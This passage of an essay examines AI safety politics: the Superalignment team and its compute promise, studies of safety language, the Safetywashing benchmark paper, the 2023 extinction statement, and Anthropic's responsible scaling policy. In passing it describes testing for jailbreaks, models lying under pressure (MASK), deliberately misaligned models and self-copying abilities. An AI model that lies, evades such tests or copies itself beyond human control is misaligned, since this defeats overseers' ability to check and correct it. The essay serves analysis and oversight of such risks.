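ChatGPT, released later that year, used much the same training. By then some advocates had given up on the words "alignment" and "safety". A company could report progress on alignment because its assistant had become more helpful, or on safety because the assistant swore less, even though nobody had learned how to control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and others began to write "AI notkilleveryoneism" when they meant the original problem. They made the name clumsy on purpose, since a marketing department is unlikely to want it. Even so, a member of a new OpenAI team called it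 the "notkilleveryoneism" team in July 2023, according to Shapira in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, and seems to have meant the word in its original sense.

### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran the existing alignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. It also admitted that human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, would not work on systems much smarter than the people giving it. OpenAI was therefore open about the gap between the two meanings of "alignment", and it added the prefix "super" to mark the older one.

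The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would train it with help from other AI systems, search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and train some badly aligned models to see whether the team's tests caught them. Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

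Few AI companies had signalled their commitment to safety with so specific a promise to divert computing power from their products. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as writing that 20% was "not a small amount". But the promise was less specific than it looked. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by that July. On one reading, safety research would get 20 units in total, or five a year over four years. If the company later used 1,000 units a year, five would be half of one percent.

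The team did not know how to interpret the 20% promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source saying it might have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it left to the end. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% under any interpretation. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of a later New Yorker investigation, gives the team's share as 1–2%. That figure is second-hand, but it agrees with what Kahn's sources said. It would also fit the first years of a plan that left most of the compute to the end.

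In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The strong model often outperformed the weak one, but did worse than it would have if trained on correct labels. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of compute held back more ambitious work.

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, who returned after most of the staff revolted. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems grew after this, while another said they had been there from the start.

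Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. The team had existed for ten months. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue similar work, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

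In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes viewed the change more favourably, which put the researchers inside the wider research division where they would be less isolated. He still thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They emphasised models then in development, whereas OpenAI had created Superalignment to prepare for models that did not yet exist.

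The promise also changed. In the summer of 2024, five senators questioned OpenAI about its safety practices, asking first whether it would honour its commitment of 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI said that it would (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman then wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (post reproduced in NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024).

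OpenAI had a fair point about the team, because it had dedicated the compute to a problem and had said in its 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute. But the problem was superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI listed misuse, bias and disinformation in the same announcement as separate, continuing work. Under Altman's later wording, filtering ChatGPT's answers could count towards the 20%. The senators had already replaced superintelligence alignment with "AI safety" in their question. They may not have known that the two differed, and OpenAI could truthfully answer yes.

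This is the clearest case where a change in the word's meaning had practical consequences. Sutskever and Leike evidently believed the older problem mattered, and both left when they could not work on it as they wished. OpenAI got credit for taking that problem seriously, then kept the percentage but broadened the work it covered.

### Counting and reading company language

Of the two main studies of company language, only *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) follows it over time. It covers 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with 180 research publications. Wilfley et al. grouped related words under 75 concepts, counted them year by year, and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

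"Alignment" appeared no more than five times in any year up to 2021, then peaked at 57 mentions in 2022, the year of InstructGPT. Mentions of "safe" and its variants rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024. "Ethics" never exceeded seven mentions in a year. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI filed under "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

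Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a technical vocabulary of safety and alignment, which they call ethics-washing. If they are right, scholars and campaigners who work on discrimination, labour and accountability lost out, while safety advocates saw their preferred word spread across OpenAI's website.

The counts are raw totals, so almost every word will appear more often in a year with more or longer articles. They also don't separate a word's different meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, but a check of the neighbouring words showed that this was mostly because it is a technical term for the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. Nobody has published the same check for "alignment", which would sort each mention by whether it concerned superintelligence or instruction-following.

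De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined meaning instead in *What is Safety?*. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "safety", and took 25 relevant documents from each. They searched with Google, so the search engine of one of the companies studied affected which documents were in the sample. They then used critical discourse analysis to code the documents by subject and rhetorical technique.

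They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, governments and users, but seldom said who would answer for actual harm. The companies described safety as a process that never ends, which makes it hard to say that anyone has failed at it. The companies also supported regulation, but with conditions. Anthropic wanted rules "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Google also explained misaligned goals with the example of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet, similar to the one in *Concrete Problems*.

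OpenAI's charter states that the company has to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In Meguid's terms, this is a claim to competence on the issue. It accepts the advocates' concern as legitimate but implies that only those who build the technology can act on it.

De and colleagues read almost everything as a bid for authority, which makes their interpretation hard to disprove. When Google wrote that leaving certain decisions to companies "would be undemocratic", De and colleagues took this as a way of strengthening Google's authority over all the other decisions. They may be right, but it is hard to imagine a statement from Google that they would have read differently. They also start from their own idea of safety, which includes inclusion, equal access and accountability, and MIRI's founders did not mean that by the word either.

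### Whether safety tests measure safety

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and 11 co-authors, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked a narrower question that they could answer with data. When a new model scores higher on a safety test, has it become safer or just more capable? A forum post with the same title had proposed the word two years earlier.

The study first gave each model a single score for general capability. It put the results of 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning on a common scale, where zero is average and one is a standard deviation above it. It then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that best separated the models. If there were only two tests, and models that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other, each test would have a weight of about 0.71. A model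 that scored 1.2 on one and 0.8 on the other would get 0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 1.4. For the 26 chat models in the study, the score based on all 12 tests captured 70.8% of the variation in their results.

Next they ranked the models once by capability and once by a safety test, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed and about 0 when they are unrelated. The example below uses five invented models, and a higher score on any safety test means a safer model.

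| Model | Capability score | Chat quality | Resistance to jailbreaks | Ignorance of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| B | −1 | 55 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| D | 1 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 3 | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

On chat quality, only B and C are out of order, each by one place. The rank correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here *S* is 1 + 1 = 2 and *n* is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. A company could raise its score on this test by training a bigger model and doing no safety work. It could not do that with the jailbreak test, which measures whether users can trick a model into breaking its rules. On the weapons test, a bigger model would tend to do worse.

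The real results, which the authors give as percentages, covered the whole range.

| Safety test | What it checks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
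| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by users | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. They were especially critical of alignment tests, which usually measure which answers people prefer. They found that the scores mostly reflect capability and computing power, so a company can raise them without making its models any safer. They also thought that "scalable oversight", the term from *Concrete Problems*, had drifted towards methods for making models better at mathematics.

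The paper's evidence about the tests is stronger than its evidence about the companies. Academics created MT-Bench to compare chatbots, and a company that advertises a high score on it may be claiming only to have a good chatbot. The paper gives one example of a company misusing a test. Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only as a contrast to the real test. The paper also blames researchers who present ordinary work as safety work to win grants, and the habit of counting whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. Safety advocates can do both. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and had the idea for the paper, had earlier led the creation of ETHICS, one of the tests that came out worst.

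A test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may be less prone to repeat misconceptions, and in that case the paper advises working on problems that scale will not fix. Companies with large computing budgets may also spend more on safety training, which would produce a correlation without any deception. Safety training cannot fully explain the correlation, however, because TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among models that had not yet had any chat training.

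Later work has supported the general worry. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then gives it a reason to lie. Larger models knew more but were no more honest, so a test can be designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. The same year, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined and sampled what they were meant to measure. The review did not recalculate the correlations, which describe models from 2024 and earlier.

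### Broadening or appropriation

Words often broaden when a field grows. "Vaccine" originally referred to cowpox, and in 1881 Louis Pasteur proposed extending it to other diseases in honour of Edward Jenner, who had used cowpox against smallpox. People don't regard this as co-option. "Alignment" could have a similar history. According to AIwire, OpenAI's alignment team had three lines of work before Superalignment: training models with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. Under that plan, InstructGPT was the first stage of an attempt to solve the older problem, and improving a product was a side effect.

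Company teams also did much of the technical work that gave the word its present meaning. MIRI had published little that anyone could try on a language model. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic had the models and the chips, and many of them were already worried about superintelligence before they had access to these resources.

Broadening becomes appropriation when somebody uses the wider meaning to gain the trust, staff or relief from criticism that people offered for the narrower one. None of the three studies can show this by itself. Wilfley and colleagues have dates but do not separate the meanings. De and colleagues examine meaning, but they collected their texts at a single time and included nothing written by advocates, so they cannot show which phrases the companies took over. Ren and colleagues can show that a safety score mostly reflects capability, but not what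 a company wanted people to conclude from it. A better study would compare dated texts from advocates and companies, sort each use of "alignment" by meaning, and compare the results with budgets. Companies rarely publish those budgets, so the Superalignment episode, where there was a figure and people willing to talk about it, is more informative than the word counts.

The advocates' loss of distinctiveness is easiest to see in recruitment. In 2014 someone who wanted to work full-time on aligning superintelligence could apply to MIRI and very few other places. In July 2023 OpenAI invited machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch", and could offer them a large salary and, in principle, the use of a fifth of its chips.

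## Company heads sign the 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a small nonprofit then about a year old, published a 22-word statement that it had written. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The signatories agreed only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team five weeks later.

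### Why it was so short

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted people to be able to sign even if they disagreed about what the danger was or what to do about it. He thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) in the New York Times. The Center first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that month to speak freely about AI. The sentence then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed it.

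By the day the statement was released, the Center for AI Safety had confirmed more than 350 signatures by email or personal contact. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Stuart Russell and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories, along with professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives "common knowledge" as one of its aims, meaning that worried experts should know about one another. Without that knowledge, most researchers in a field can privately worry about something but keep quiet because each thinks the others would find the worry ridiculous. Everybody then takes the silence as proof that nobody is worried. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and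 that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

Any demand in the Center's statement would have made the signatures harder to interpret. Few people at the leading companies had signed a letter that March calling for a six-month pause, and an outsider could not tell whether the others doubted the danger or just disliked the remedy. Signing the Center's statement clearly meant that the signatory took the danger seriously, but by making no demands, the Center gave up any hold over what the signatories did next.

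Signing required little of the company heads, because the statement's one sentence sets no deadline or test and makes nobody responsible for mitigating the risk. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that its preamble was more than twice as long. Altman was warier of specific duties. A few days earlier, he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, though he soon took this back. He did support some rules, including licences for makers of the most advanced models and an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Critics saw this support as a bid for regulatory capture.

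No leader from Meta signed, however, and Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research, rejected the idea that AI threatened human survival.

### What the Center gained

The Center's forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope that the statement would move the subject into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming odd. It quickly succeeded. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and said his government was looking at it very carefully. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament. In November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm from the most advanced models.

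It is hard to say how much of this the Center caused. ChatGPT was six months old, Hinton's resignation had already made headlines, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden earlier in May. Still, the president of the Commission quoted in full a sentence written by a year-old nonprofit, which is unusual.

The Center for AI Safety got less of the credit for the statement than the executives who signed it. The Center headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but the New York Times credited "Industry Leaders" in its headline and DW credited "Top AI executives", although both named the Center in the article. The executives' signatures probably helped to put the statement in the news, but they also encouraged readers to associate the warning with the executives. In Bonnie Meguid's terms, the issue became more prominent, and part of its ownership may have passed to the companies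 on the same day.

William Gamson would say that the Center had gained acceptance. The signing alone was not co-optation, because the statement asked for no new advantages that anyone could grant or refuse. The charge has to be that the companies later used their stated concern to weaken calls for stronger measures. Many people who make the charge start by doubting that the companies were worried at all. On the day the statement was released, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

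### Alexander's case for sincerity

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest reply to that suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He distinguishes three versions of it and considers them all "clearly false". The first is that the companies are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everybody must be clever enough to do office work. The second is that they want to draw attention away from plagiarism and water use. The third, and the most popular, is regulatory capture.

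He argues first that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for their work on neural networks, began campaigning in 2023, as did Hinton. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were a corporate plot.

Other experts left the companies at some cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

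These signals required sacrifice, so they are good evidence that the people who left believe what they say, but weaker evidence about the executives who stayed. The people who left are also not very independent of the companies, since they had worked there and many came from the same small community as the founders. Alexander relies on a survey for a wider sample.

### Checking the survey

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys that AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run since 2016. The team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed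 people it had invited by mistake.

The team asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Across all three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Alexander reports the result correctly and quotes the wording in full. People who repeat it as a 10% chance of extinction misreport it, because a respondent who expected humans to survive under the permanent control of machines could also have given a high number.

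A 10% response rate would matter if worried researchers were more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely to reply as other researchers, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 34%. If they were five times as likely, it would be about 17%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much self-selection could matter. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the question before the event began, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range. Other differences from the 2023 survey include a small change in wording and a gap of more than two years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared how different groups of researchers had responded to the 2023 survey, but no such check can reveal the opinions of people who never answered.

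The wording of the questions also affects the estimates. The 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the team asked a similar-sounding question, about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. After the 2023 survey, critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk, but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

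The survey still shows that people outside the companies worry about extinction too. Even 17% of published AI researchers would include many people with no AI products to sell. But the survey doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because it probably included too few insiders. The leading companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers to survey.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) provides some evidence of a gap between academics and company staff. In interviews with 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025, the academics were more sceptical that AI would soon improve itself at explosive speed. The sample is small, though, and a person can doubt an explosion and still fear extinction.

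Independent experts also disagree with one another. A quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything". Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that fifty Nordic researchers and experts were just as divided when a Swedish newspaper questioned them. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought the evidence very weak.

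Worried researchers also do not necessarily want what the campaign groups want. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it was, and 34% said slower.

### What the company heads said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was debating MIRI's strategy before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, when he had no job in the technology industry. On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript.

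In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Dario Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that they build a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

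Altman's record is similar. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

This is the hardest of the three arguments to rebut, because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and its share price could not have motivated anyone in 2013. The 2013 date also means that Amodei and Yudkowsky could each have influenced the other years before the company existed.

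### Whether the plot would make sense

The last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Companies with dangerous products have usually played the danger down, as tobacco companies did for decades. An executive who says his product might kill everybody gives legislators a reason to restrict it and plaintiffs something to quote. Promoting its use for ordinary work such as accounting would be a safer way to impress business customers.

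Accounts from the companies' own staff also suggest that the fear is sincere. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If the fear were hype, one would expect executives to sound more alarmed in public than in private.

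Still, this is the weakest of the three arguments. Companies often make bad decisions, and the harm from a warning is spread across the whole industry and may come years after the benefits, while a single company can benefit in its next funding round.

### Uses of a sincere belief

Alexander's arguments work well against the claim that the executives invented their fear, but much less well against critics who accept that the fear is real and ask how the companies use it.

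Executives who sincerely believe AI could cause extinction still choose when to say so. They can talk about extinction when discussing future systems and about productivity when discussing next month's release. Coxon's remark about press interviews supports both this reading and Alexander's, since executives who tone down their fears for reporters are choosing which audience hears them. Altman took both approaches within about a week in May 2023, when he objected to the draft European law and then signed the statement.

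Early belief alone doesn't explain later conduct either. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017 and now runs one of the companies at the front of it, though his belief has stayed much the same. He would explain the change in his position by the Race to the Top, while his critics would point to money and competition. A transcript from 2013 is compatible with both explanations.

Fear of AI can even be a reason to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A person who reasons this way can sign the extinction statement sincerely and keep building AI.

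Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, criticised the signatories in 2023, telling the Guardian that they were the people who could actually pause AI if they wanted to. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, said something similar in 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's cooperation and could stop on their own.

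A warning can benefit the company that gives it, whatever the motive. A researcher who fears extinction will probably prefer an employer who shares the fear. A minister who has just heard about the danger may ask the person who described it to help write the rules. Both effects can occur without anyone planning them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind seems to have understood this. When Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed her and 11 other current and former employees of the big AI companies, it asked about marketing, and she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

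So the evidence for sincerity is good, but it settles less than Alexander suggests, because co-optation doesn't depend on motive.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Other critics object to talk of extinction, whoever raises it. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

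Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a more specific version of the charge in *Mind the Gap* (2024), written with Sarah Myers West and Whittaker. They argued that discussion of AI and national security had concentrated on whether a chatbot might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. There was far less discussion of how armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and to select targets, with civilians' lives at stake. Khlaaf also doubts that the extinction forecasts are scientific. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says a scientific claim must be falsifiable, to avoid "the nature of religious arguments".

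The obvious reply is that people can worry about two things at once. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) made this reply to *Nature* that summer, and Hendrycks had already given it to his own critics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' argument in more detail, as a series of premises. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The critics conclude that it therefore distracts from present harms.

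Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and in any case extra money could pay for work on both present and future problems. They also note, correctly, that many signatories of the 2023 statement had no commercial interest in it, but headlines can still focus on executives even when hundreds of professors sign. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 pause letter, so he also has a side in the dispute.

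Companies can also benefit from the charge that talk of extinction distracts from current problems. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved people's full attention. Meta was the only large developer whose leaders had not signed the statement, and a company that wants to release its models freely has a reason to prefer that nobody talks about extinction.

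The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harm, or a benefit, and then rated how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms.

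This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes people forget about discrimination. The AI Impacts survey supports the same conclusion. In it, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

But most of the critics were talking about institutions, and the experiments tested individuals. A reader can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year cannot easily add an eleventh. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open what happens to policy agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The participants also read only a few headlines at one sitting, and people who follow the news for years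 might respond differently. Hoes and Gilardi did not vary who gave the warning, so the experiments cannot show whether a warning from Altman has a different effect from one from Hendrycks.

Governments had a mixed record in 2023. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained to Sunak that the summit had shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. But two days before it opened, Biden signed an executive order that covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous capabilities. In December the European Union agreed on an AI Act that dealt mostly with existing uses, such as facial recognition and software that screens job applicants.

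## Promises to pause: how responsible scaling policies spread and changed

The extinction statement did not commit the executives who signed it to any action. Less than four months later, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic published what it called a responsible scaling policy, which promised to stop training its models if their abilities outran its safeguards. The term now covers any company's published rules that make further AI development or release depend on tests for dangerous capabilities and on safeguards.

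The idea of responsible scaling policies came from METR, a safety advocate that was then ARC Evals, a team inside Paul Christiano's nonprofit. The team became independent as METR in December 2023. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) credited the framework to Christiano and ARC Evals, and thanked the team for "substantial advice and collaboration". METR's own description, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), came out a week later.

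Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, helped METR develop and promote the idea. In *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post about pausing AI, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy.

### From a test result to a decision

METR wanted each policy to specify which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which safeguards would contain them, how the company would notice them in time, whether it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready, and how outsiders could check that it was keeping its word. METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since a company would stop only if its tests found danger. It also admitted that the science of such tests was very new.

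Anthropic's version had "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company put its 2023 models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

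Anthropic's test for self-copying was a list of tasks with a pass mark of 50%. It could not test a model continuously during training, so it planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. To avoid discovering a danger too late, Anthropic aimed to design tests that a model would pass at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model became dangerous.

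Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and a sixfold safety margin means that tests should trigger a warning from 10 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before 10 units, finds nothing, and tests it again just before 40. The warning comes late, but the model is still about a third below the danger level. If the margin were threefold, the model would become dangerous at 30 units, and the company would train past that level between tests.

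Now suppose the model completes 55% of the tasks. Anthropic first has to check whether its ASL-3 security is ready, meaning that criminals and other attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) If the security is ready, Anthropic switches it on and continues training. If not, it has to pause and investigate.

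| What Anthropic finds | What its 2023 policy required |
|---|---|
| The test was too cautious, and the model is not close to ASL-3 | Write new tests, update the policy, then resume |
| The model is close to ASL-3 | Stay paused until the ASL-3 security is in place |
| The model has already reached ASL-3 | Lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them |
| A model already on sale turns out to pass the test | Stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for emergencies |

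A model that was allowed to finish training still could not be released until leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each subject trying, and failing, to get seriously dangerous help from it.

The first row of the table is the weak point, because the company that wants to resume training also decides whether its own test was too cautious. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up to hold it to its mission, but neither METR nor a government could veto a change.

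Anthropic adopted METR's framework, but its first policy was stricter than METR's model policy about when reckless rivals could justify an exception. METR would have let a company carry on if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have had to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic envisaged loosening its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. It also wrote in a footnote that danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous.

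### The objection from people who wanted a stop

In October 2023, Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, criticised the policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. His main complaint was that they never stated how much risk was acceptable. American regulators require a nuclear reactor design to have a theoretical risk of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic named abilities that would trigger precautions but gave no figure for the chance of disaster once those precautions were in place, so nobody could show that it was low enough.

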